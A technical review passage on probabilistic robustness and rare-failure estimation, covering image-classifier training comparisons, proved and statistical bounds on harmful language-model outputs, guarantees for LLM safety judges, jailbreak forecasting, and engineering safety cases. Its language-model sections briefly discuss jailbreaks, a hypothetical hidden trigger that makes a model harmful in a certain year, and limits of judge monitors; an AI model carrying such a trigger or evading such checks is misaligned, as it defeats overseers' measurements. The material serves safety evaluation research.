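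exp(−c₁‖z − x‖²) × exp(c₂ℓ(z, y)).

The left-hand factor is Gaussian noise around x, and the right-hand factor is larger for images with a higher loss. The program then trains on the samples but weights each one by exp(−βℓ), so those with a higher loss count less. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir argue that this keeps a few extreme examples from dominating training.

They derive the method from a lower bound on local probabilistic robustness, stated in terms of a divergence between two distributions. The bound reduces to something simpler. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so by Markov's inequality

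failure probability ≤ (mean loss under Gaussian noise) / 0.69.

For example, a mean loss of 0.07 limits the failure probability to about 10%. Tightening this bound requires reducing the mean loss under noise, which noise training already does. With many samples of a single image and β = c₂, the weights exactly cancel the bias toward harmful images, so the method becomes an indirect form of noise training.

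Unlike the ideal method, the program draws only one sample per image. Setting β = c₂ would then make the weights so uneven that they would nearly remove the hard images from training. The experiments therefore use β = 0.001 with c₂ = 0.42. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that, for large batches, this amounts to minimizing the entropic risk at t = 0.419 on slightly reweighted data.

With β this small, a sample with a loss of 10 gets a weight only 1% lower than one with a loss of 0. Yet the paper reports that removing the weights lowered the robustness of a large CIFAR-100 network under strong noise from 67.12% to 63.98%. (CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.) For a smaller network, the figure went from 59.78% to 59.83%. The paper gives no spread over repeated runs, and ordinary variation between runs could account for much of the larger difference.

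### The 2022 result and the later benchmark

Robey and colleagues reported that training on the tail average clearly beat other methods on CIFAR-10. At ρ = 1%, their network scored 88.55%, against 82.90% for the best of five adversarially trained networks. (They describe the lead as more than six points, but these figures give 5.65.) Its accuracy on clean images was 93.82%, about half a point below standard training. Under attack by projected gradient descent (PGD), its accuracy was only 0.71%, compared with 50.02% for the adversarially trained network. The lead was smaller on photographs of house numbers (91.74% against 89.92% for the next best method, noise training) and on handwritten digits (98.54% against 98.34%).

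In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *PRBench*. They trained 229 networks on seven datasets and found that adversarial training generally gave better probabilistic robustness than methods designed for it. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, training on PGD perturbations scored 98.01% at ρ = 1%, compared with 92.56% for training on the tail average.

The two scores have different denominators. Robey and colleagues counted all test images, while Zhang and colleagues counted only images that the network classifies correctly without a perturbation. Multiplying Zhang and colleagues' score by the network's clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classifies both correctly and robustly. The last column of the table gives this product, calculated from the published figures; *PRBench* does not report it.

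| Training method | Clean accuracy, 2025 | 2022 score, all images | 2025 score, correctly classified images | 2025, all images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 79.17% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 79.19% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| Tail average (CVaR) | 89.91% | 88.55% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 82.32% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | not tested | 98.14% | 85.9% |
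| AT-PR | 86.35% | not tested | 98.24% | 84.8% |

KL-PGD, a variant that Zhang and colleagues introduced, searches for the perturbation that changes the network's output probabilities most, instead of the one with the highest loss.

Of every 100 test images, the standard network classifies about 95 correctly, and about 85 of those stay correct under nearly all perturbations. The PGD network classifies about 84 correctly, and 82 of those stay correct. Its 98% counts only the images it classifies correctly, a smaller set that probably lacks many of the hardest images. Measured over all test images, PGD training drops from near the top of these six methods to last, and training with uniform noise ranks first.

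Zhang and colleagues defend their count by arguing that a network that is "robustly wrong" about an image does not deserve credit for it. They cite *GREAT Score*'s view that for a misclassified image "the robustness should be 0". But scoring such images 0 and averaging over all images gives the products in the last column. Leaving them out of the average is more lenient. The products also match the corrected risk of Bungert and colleagues, under which a misclassified image never passes.

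The count over correctly classified images measures only how likely noise is to overturn a correct prediction, which separates the effect of noise from ordinary errors. A user choosing a network for a task with random noise and no attacker needs the count over all images, because a wrong answer does the same damage whether or not noise caused it.

The denominator explains only part of the disagreement. In the recalculated scores, the tail average leads PGD training by one point, compared with six in 2022. PGD training scored almost the same in both experiments (82.3% and 82.2%), but the tail average fell from 88.6% to 83.2%, and its clean accuracy was about four points lower than in 2022. The training setups evidently differed. The 2025 tail-average network had 33% accuracy under one PGD attack but 0% under two stronger attacks, which suggests that the weaker attack failed to find existing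 errors.

The noise baseline changed even more, from 79.2% to 89.4%. In 2022, training on noise had almost no effect, with an average accuracy on noisy images of 91.15%, against 91.31% after standard training. Wang and colleagues had found a clear benefit at the same radius, from 89.4% to 92.4%, while PGD training gave 88.1%. The 2022 noise baseline was therefore probably too weak, which made the tail average look better by comparison.

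All these scores at ρ = 1% are also imprecise for individual images, because both teams drew only 100 perturbations per image. An image passes if the model fails on at most one of them, so an image with a true failure probability of 2% would still pass 40% of the time.

### Stronger noise and larger networks

Uniform-noise training works best close to the radius used in training. The next table gives the average accuracy under uniform noise for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again over all test images. Every method except standard training used a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03 when colour values run from 0 to 1. The averages are calculated by multiplying figures from Zhang and colleagues, and are slightly too low because they leave out cases where noise corrects a wrong prediction.

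| Training method | Test radius 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

Adversarial training holds up much better than uniform-noise training when the actual noise is three or four times as strong as expected, which is an advantage if nobody knows how strong the noise will be. Training on stronger noise is another option. The network trained on Gaussian noise outperforms KL-PGD up to a radius of 0.1, and on small perturbations it scores only about half a point lower than the network trained on uniform noise. The Gaussian noise was evidently stronger than uniform noise with the same nominal radius, since it also caused more errors in the standard network.

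Wang and colleagues found the same pattern at a test radius of about 0.1. A network trained on uniform noise with a radius of 8/255 classified 76.0% of noisy images correctly, compared with 86.1% for their PGD network. A network trained on uniform noise with the full radius of 0.1 reached 89.9%, but its accuracy on clean images fell to 87.9%, slightly below the PGD network's.

Larger networks reduce the advantage of adversarial training further. Zhang and colleagues also trained vision transformers that had been pretrained on other images. For the largest, with 307 million weights, the share of CIFAR-10 images that were correctly classified and robust at ρ = 1% was 96.0% after uniform-noise training, 94.9% after standard training and 86.5% after PGD training. Even at a radius of 0.12, its average accuracy was 89.1% after uniform-noise training and 85.6% after PGD training. These figures,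 too, are the published scores multiplied by clean accuracy.

The tests of probabilistic adversarial training used strong noise, with scales from 0.1 to 0.2. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir report 80.62% robustness at scale 0.2, compared with 77.03% for PGD training and 78.77% for CLP, which penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. CLP was the next best of the methods they list for this comparison with similar clean accuracy. At scale 0.1, the scores were 95.53% for probabilistic adversarial training, 95.26% for PGD training and 95.37% for CLP. These figures must also leave out misclassified images, since clean accuracy was only about 82%.

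Over all images, the new method still beats CLP at the highest scale, 66.5% to 65.6%, but trails it at the lowest, 78.8% to 79.4%. Its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 32.53%, compared with 45.80% for PGD training, so its gain under random noise came with a considerable loss of worst-case robustness. The experiments include neither noise training nor the tail average. Noise training is the more important omission because the method's own theory leads back to it.

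### Performance on new images

A network can be much less robust on new images than on its training images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Wang and colleagues, the PGD network's accuracy under attack was 67.3% on training images and 40.1% on test images, a gap of 27.2 points. Under random perturbations, its gap was 8.2 points and the noise-trained network's was 5.7 points, about the same as a standard network's gap on clean images.

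The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues shows similar differences for ResNet-18. The gap between training and test images in average robustness to small random perturbations was 3.9 points for the tail average, 4.8 for uniform noise, 6.2 for standard training, 11.4 for PGD training and 11.7, the largest, for AT-PR. These gaps must cover all images, because the PGD network scored 99.63% on correctly classified test images, and adding 11.4 points would put its training score above 100%. One variant of adversarial training, which trains on attacked images and also penalizes the difference between the outputs for clean and attacked images, had a gap of only 5.3 points, but its clean accuracy was just 74%.

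Both teams offer theoretical explanations. Wang and colleagues show that an upper bound on the gap under random noise grows only with the logarithm of the width of the network's widest layer. For adversarial training, the corresponding measure of complexity grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of input values. Zhang and colleagues study how much the trained network depends on any single training image. A small change in the weights can abruptly change the worst perturbation, and with it the direction of the next training step. This adds a term to their bound that grows with the radius and does not vanish as the training set grows. Their bound for the tail average lacks this term. A larger upper bound does not prove a larger gap, but the measured gaps are mostly consistent with these bounds.

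### Training time

Robey and colleagues presented the tail average as requiring considerably less computation than adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues measured the reverse on ResNet-18, where one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 61 seconds with the tail average and 30 seconds with PGD training. The tail average's 20 perturbations per image take more time than PGD's ten search steps. AT-PR took 160 seconds because it runs several searches and compares the results. Uniform-noise training took 3 seconds, the same as standard training. Probabilistic adversarial training took about 7 minutes per pass, though on different hardware.

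Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that separate methods for improving probabilistic robustness may have little practical use, since adversarial training already improves it. Their overall ranking supports this, but it gives clean accuracy only one-seventh of the weight, and its two measures of robustness to random noise leave out misclassified images. If random noise is the only concern, noise training keeps more images correctly classified at its training radius than adversarial training does, and takes a tenth of the time. The case for adversarial training is much stronger if an attacker may be present. Under the strongest attack they tried, the PGD-trained network classified 46.34% of images correctly, while the network trained on uniform noise classified none correctly.

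### Blur, brightness and medical images

The training comparisons above all use noise that changes each colour value independently. Real equipment also produces blur, shifts in brightness and other changes that affect many pixels together. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) tested two standard networks on PathMNIST images with random amounts of six kinds of corruption. PathMNIST contains 107,180 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes.

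ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of clean images correctly. Its robustness score was 77.03% for changes in colour saturation, 66.03% when the image was out of focus and 40.20% under motion blur. For brightness, the score was 62.84% in one direction and 76.83% in the other. The larger ResNet-50 had higher clean accuracy and did better on defocused images (72.32%), but it was hardly better under motion blur (40.74%) and slightly worse for saturation (76.89%). If these scores follow the protocol of *PRBench* and cover only correctly classified images, ResNet-18 classified 36% of all images correctly under motion blur.

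The study does not compare training methods, so it does not show whether noise training or adversarial training would help. In the earlier PRoA tests, adversarial training helped only against blur, which is a reason for caution about it. For a hospital scanner, the most direct approach would be to add realistic blur and brightness changes to the training images and then measure accuracy over all images, including those the model already gets wrong.

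## Measurements on language models: the probability of rare harmful outputs

Most tests of image classifiers measure a perturbation by its size, but text has no comparable measure. Counting changed words doesn't work, because adding "not" to a question reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve the meaning. Testers of language models therefore usually define a distribution over whole prompts rather than a ball around one prompt. This distribution is the specification, so a claim that a model responds harmfully to fewer than one prompt in a million is meaningless unless the distribution is stated.

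The output is random as well. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth time. Let h(x) be the probability that a random answer to prompt x is harmful, according to a fixed check such as a word list or a classifier. This gives three different failure probabilities:

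- Over answers: h(x) for one chosen prompt.
- Over prompts: the share of prompts for which h(x) is above a threshold.
- Over both: the average of h(x), which is the chance that one random answer to one random prompt is harmful.

As with images, the average does not show whether a few prompts cause most of the harm or many prompts each cause a little.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token, so h(x) is either 0 or 1 and only the prompt is random.

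### A test with known answers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is the first systematic study of such estimates. Wu and Hilton worked at temperature 0 and estimated how often a given token ranks first as the next token after a random prompt. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers, and eight prompt distributions, including ones based on English words, Python code and hexadecimal characters. They drew nearly all tokens independently, so the prompts had the vocabulary of English or code but did not form sentences.

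To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion random prompts from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

One approach was importance sampling, which draws mainly from regions where the model fails and corrects for this with weights. Suppose a target token ranks first exactly when three positions in the prompt each hold one particular token, and each of these tokens has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the event has probability 10⁻⁹. If the sampler raises each probability to one half, one draw in eight produces the event. Each such draw gets a weight of 0.002³, or 8 × 10⁻⁹, so the weighted average is again 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to decide which tokens to favour. One version kept the tokens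 independent. The other changed one token at a time in a Markov chain, which lets it find tokens that produce the event only in combination.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary prompts without searching for one that causes the event. It records the activations, which are the numbers inside the network, just before the last step, and estimates how often they would lead the model to output the target token. The better version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different prompts, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the event requires both parts to be extreme, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. About three prompts in the sample would have an extreme first part and about three an extreme second part, but probably none would have both. Combining these parts gives roughly ten artificial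 samples with both, out of 4.3 billion, which is close to the true probability of 1 in 400 million. This works only if the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated does not guarantee.

Both versions of importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation. The independent version did best on the smaller models, and the Markov chain version did best on the larger ones. A simpler form of extrapolation, which fits a normal distribution to the target token's shortfall, did barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

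Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue extrapolation, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find a prompt that causes the event. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) relates this problem to safety using the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A search would have to find an input that signals that year. The experiments included no hidden trigger of this kind, so they do not show that extrapolation would detect one.

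### How to score an estimate of one in a billion

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate p̂ of a true probability p by

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returned, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. They fitted the curve using the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in practice.

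Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this score with

p^(a−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−a) dt, integrated from p to p̂.

The parameter a sets how much larger the penalty is for an underestimate than for an overestimate. Without ε, a = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's score, and a = 1.5 gives a penalty of 3.0 for a tenfold error in either direction. The small constant ε keeps the penalty for a zero estimate finite. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu used at a = 1.5, that penalty is about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. The score is proper, so a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting honestly.

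They also adapted multi-level splitting, which Webb and colleagues had used on images. Splitting requires small changes to each sample, which are hard to define for text, so the new method changes activations instead of prompts. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from ordinary prompts, samples from it, and moves the samples in stages toward the region where the model's top prediction is the target token.

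On the same models and range of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, the ranking depended on the penalty for underestimating. At a = 1.5, splitting beat every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. At a = 2, activation extrapolation beat splitting because extrapolation tends to overestimate and so avoids the heavier penalty. Importance sampling lost the lead it had in 2024, probably because the fitted curve no longer corrected its estimates of zero.

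None of these methods gives reliable figures for individual tokens. The spread of their errors across tokens ranged from a factor of about 4 to over 1,000. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest events, since a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Splitting may also reach activations that no actual text produces. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certificates.

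These experiments cover single tokens, whereas harmful behavior usually takes a whole answer. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often Qwen 3 4B gives rare harmful answers. They mix its output scores with those of a variant with less safety training, which gives harmful answers more often. This method needed 30 times fewer sampled answers than plain sampling. By their account, importance sampling in an earlier study of full answers needed 10 to 20 times fewer.

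### Proved bounds for one prompt

All possible answers to one prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. A program can therefore explore part of the tree and add up exact probabilities, much as the methods for small networks do with boxes. The total probability of the harmful answers it finds is a lower bound on h(x), and one minus the total probability of the harmless answers it finds is an upper bound.

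*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes only the lower bound. It uses the model's activations to guide the search toward harmful branches. If the guidance is poor, the search finds fewer of them, but the bound remains correct.

They compared this search with ordinary sampling on four prompts, using a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Sampling found no harmful answers, so its 95% intervals started at zero and ended between 3.8% and 28.4%. The search nearly always proved a positive lower bound, but the bound never exceeded about 1.3 in a million. For Phi-4 at temperature 1, the lower bound was 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the sampling interval reached 26.4%, so the true probability could lie anywhere in a range spanning thirteen orders of magnitude.

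Such a bound proves that harmful answers are possible but doesn't show that they matter. It also depends on how answers are checked for harm. Three of the four experiments checked answers against a list of three terms, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would count as harmful.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute both bounds. Their program always extends the most likely unfinished answer, and they prove that no other order resolves everything above a given probability in fewer runs of the model. They call a prompt risky if they prove its harm probability is above 10%, safe if they prove it is at most 10%, and open otherwise.

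The experiments covered five models with 4 to 70 billion weights and three tasks: leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts that combined an ordinary test request with an adversarial context. The table gives the toxicity results for answers of at most 32 tokens.

| Model | Average bounds on harm probability | Risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
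| Qwen3-4B | 9–32% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21–43% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61–100% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68–97% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76–98% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method. That method also avoids statistical error, because it adds up the exact probabilities of the different answers it draws, counting each answer once.

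An ordinary binomial test would be a stronger baseline to compare with BEAVER. If at least four of ten sampled answers are toxic, the harm probability is above 10% with 98.7% confidence. Sampling ten answers takes at most 320 runs of the model, while BEAVER averaged 595 runs per toxicity prompt on Gemma. A prompt with a harm probability of 68%, the lower end of Gemma's average, would produce at least four toxic answers in ten 98% of the time. BEAVER's advantage is that an unlucky sample cannot make its verdicts wrong.

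The number of partial answers grows quickly with length, which limits the method to short texts. Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the chain and searched only the answer that followed. When the code drafted in the chain passed the security check, the final answer was still certified risky in 22% of cases for one such model and 49% for another.

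### From single prompts to a distribution of prompts

The 300 prompts are a random sample, so the binomial reasoning for images applies here too. Wadhwa and colleagues count the prompts certified as risky and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for their share of the distribution, which they call the distributional risk. For toxicity, the lower bound on this risk at 95% confidence is between 83% and 90% for the three weakest models, 14% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. For email addresses, the lower bound is at least 42% for every model. For insecure code, it is at least 27% for every model and reaches 46% for Llama-3.3-70B.

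These are lower bounds on the risky share, because open prompts count as not risky. The number of safe prompts gives an upper bound in the same way. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the lower bound is 14%, and 142 safe prompts out of 300 give an upper bound of about 58%. More prompts would narrow this range only a little, because about a third of them would still be open. The percentages describe a distribution built from adversarial contexts, so they do not predict how often ordinary users will receive toxic text.

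*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for defining prompt distributions. A tester specifies the elements of a scenario and how they connect, and the program turns random combinations of them into prompts. In one set of tests, the researchers used it to generate driving scenes in a simulator and question two models that accept images, with 200 scenes per test.

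When asked whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL was correct in 78% to 88% of scenes in clear weather but only 3% to 10% in heavy rain, with 95% confidence. Chaudhary and colleagues call this a critical safety failure. The intervals are sound, but how much they show about safety depends on the question. Here the correct answer was always yes, so the model erred by ruling out turns that were possible, and a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%.

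Lumos can also average BEAVER's bounds over a distribution of prompts, which gives a probability over both prompts and answers. Chaudhary and colleagues did this for ten privacy tests with 50 prompts each. On average, the probability that Qwen3-4B would not reveal a private email address was between 52% and 76%. They conclude that the model has at least a 24% chance of revealing one. However, for 50 prompts, the standard form of their inequality adds a margin of at least 21 percentage points on each side. The two margins total at least 42 points, but the reported range is only 24 points wide, so the 24% figure may not hold with 95% confidence.

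Chaudhary and colleagues also sampled one answer per prompt and estimated the probability of no leak at between 94% and 99%. If the answers were drawn from the same probabilities that BEAVER analyzes, this method would give an unbiased estimate of the same average, so this range and BEAVER's could not both be right. They attribute the difference to decoding, the rule for choosing tokens. The sampled answers used the model's default decoding settings, while BEAVER's range applies to the model's unmodified token probabilities. If this fully explains the difference, changing the decoding settings alone reduced leaks from at least 24% to at most 6%.

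### Guarantees for a model that checks another model

Developers often use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer is safe to release. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the judge's error rate over random prompt-answer pairs. The bound holds even if the judge is trained on the same examples used to certify it.

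A judge's low error rate on its training examples normally proves little, because the judge may have memorized them. PAC-Bayes theory bounds this risk using the number of bits needed to describe what the judge learned. Few judges have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them would fit thousands of examples by chance. Lamb and colleagues start from a finished judge, train a very small adjustment to it, and compress that adjustment. For an 8-billion-weight judge, sharing one scale factor across all layers cut the smallest adjustment from 576 bits to 80.

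Suppose the judge errs on 5% of 10,000 training examples. The PAC-Bayes formula then gives a true error rate of at most 8.0% for the 80-bit adjustment and 13.8% for the 576-bit one, with 95% confidence. If the judge had the same 5% error rate on 10,000 examples not used for training, a binomial bound would give about 5.4%. The PAC-Bayes bound is therefore useful mainly when labelled examples are too scarce to set some aside for testing. Across five judges, four datasets and two measures of error, the shared scale factor gave the tightest bound in all 40 cases.

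A low error rate doesn't guarantee that the judge catches harmful answers. If 2% of answers are harmful, a judge that labels every answer safe has an error rate of only 2%. A safety claim would need a separate bound on errors among the harmful answers.

The certificates differ in where chance enters and in which changes invalidate them.

| Certificate | Deterministic or statistical | Changes that invalidate it |
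|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues, one prompt | Deterministic | Model, prompt, decoding or harm check |
| BEAVER, one prompt | Deterministic | Model, prompt, decoding, harm check or maximum length |
| BEAVER, distributional risk | Deterministic for each prompt, statistical for their share | The same, or the prompt distribution |
| Lumos, driving tests | Statistical | Model, decoding, scene distribution or answer check |
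| Lamb and colleagues, judge | Statistical | The monitored model, its decoding, its system prompt or the prompt distribution |

A system prompt is an instruction that a developer places before each user's message. Changing one sentence of it changes every full prompt, so even a deterministic bound no longer applies. Retraining the model also invalidates the bound. The judge's certificate, however, holds simultaneously for every adjustment the developer might have chosen, so the developer can retrain the adjustment on the same examples and recompute the bound, but a new version of the monitored model requires new examples.

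### Forecasts from a small test to a large deployment

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. In an example from Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors*, a jailbreaking technique fails thousands of times in testing but succeeds after a million attempts in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures of safety training from tests in which none occurs.

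A prompt's harm probability h(x) is informative even when every sampled answer is harmless. One prompt may have a harm probability of 10⁻⁴ and another 10⁻¹², which makes the first much more likely to cause a failure. The method ranks the test prompts by h(x) and extrapolates from the highest values.

Suppose the top 1% of prompts have harm probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold rarer prompt. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by the same factor, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then have a harm probability of about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to the score

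−ln(−ln h(x))

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of their rank. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions but not all.

The tests compared straight-line forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts with the actual maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time, but their average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

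Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which a program can compute directly. The chance of any harmful answer is more relevant, but estimating it requires many samples for each prompt. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated this chance, and the forecast was right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed one half for the worst prompt.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each prompt once. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous, because small probabilities add up. With 1,000 test prompts, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

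In all these experiments, the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt to the model or find new uses for it. The largest comparison of maxima used 90,000 prompts, whereas deployed models receive billions of queries a day. A forecast for real use therefore has to extend the line much further than anyone has checked.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a 2026 conference paper, shows mathematically that part of the method's error is a systematic tendency to forecast too much risk, which is consistent with the finding that only 34% of forecasts were too low. The method can instead forecast too little risk if the test misses a rare group of prompts with a high failure rate. For example, if one prompt in a million contains a trigger that always causes harm, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of missing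 it, and the line fitted to the other prompts gives no information about the trigger.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes to reduce forecast error by fine-tuning the model so that the forecast from a small sample matches the failures in a larger one. This substantially reduced the error on new data in a password game for a language model and in a simple grid world. The paper also reports better forecasts on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. This training can only correct for failures that appear in the larger sample, so the forecast would still miss a trigger absent from both samples.

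## Evidence from operation: turning a failure probability into a safety case

Engineers were approving systems that can fail long before neural networks, by setting a maximum probability for each dangerous event and collecting evidence that the system stays below it. A robustness estimate can be part of this evidence, but it describes one component under an assumed distribution, while the limit applies to harm from the whole system in actual use.

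### Failures per demand and failures per hour

The unit for measuring reliability depends on how a system operates. Zhao separates on-demand systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, from systems that run continuously, such as flight control. Engineers rate a shutdown system by its probability of failure per demand and a flight controller by its failures per hour.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets a band for a safety function's failure rate, measured per demand if the function has to act at most once a year and per hour if it acts more often. The table adds the amount of failure-free testing, calculated with the 3/N rule, needed to show with 95% confidence that a function meets the upper end of its band.

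| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

Aviation regulators are stricter still. On a large aircraft, a fault that would cause a fatal crash must have an average probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe the same limit as a failure nobody should expect in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. The figure comes from accident records. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators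 wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in 10 million hours and divided this allowance among an assumed 100 dangerous faults.

These limits apply to what a system does, and regulators do not expect anyone to measure failure rates for software alone. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sorts software into levels by the harm its failure could cause and prescribes development and checking work for each level, but it does not convert a level into a failure rate. IEC 61508 likewise prescribes software development techniques for each SIL. Much of this work consists of tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, which is impossible for the learned weights of a neural network. A safety case for a network therefore has to rely more on measured failure rates than one for ordinary software does.

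### How far testing in operation can go

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical test can confirm that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 3/N rule, the test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies continuously would still take 342 years.

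Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a judgment of how plausible each failure rate is and updates it with evidence. If all rates seem equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without a failure, the chance that the next s hours also pass without one is

t / (t + s).

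A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Someone with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can claim more, but that claim then rests mostly on those reasons.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this kind of calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before we could say with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

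Waymo has since covered a substantial part of the shorter distance. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the company, analysed 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver up to January 2025. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries than in their benchmark for human drivers. Deaths are too rare for such a comparison, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average American driver would have a 54% chance of covering 56.7 million miles without a death. Inferring a low death rate from the injury figures requires assuming that the same proportion of crashes are fatal for self-driving cars as for human drivers.

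The calculations also assume that the system stays the same. A developer who retrains the network after 50 million miles has a new network and needs to argue why the old miles still count as evidence for it.

### From a robustness score to a claim about harm

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British nuclear operators must have one by law. A common format puts one claim at the top, such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe", and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests directly on evidence. The safety case's author must also justify each breakdown, for example by showing that the smaller claims cover every known hazard.

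In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) worked through such a case for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. They began with a hazard study, in which experts ask, for each data flow, what would happen if a value were wrong, late or missing. If the camera network misclassifies an object, for example, the vehicle may navigate erratically and come too close to a pipeline.

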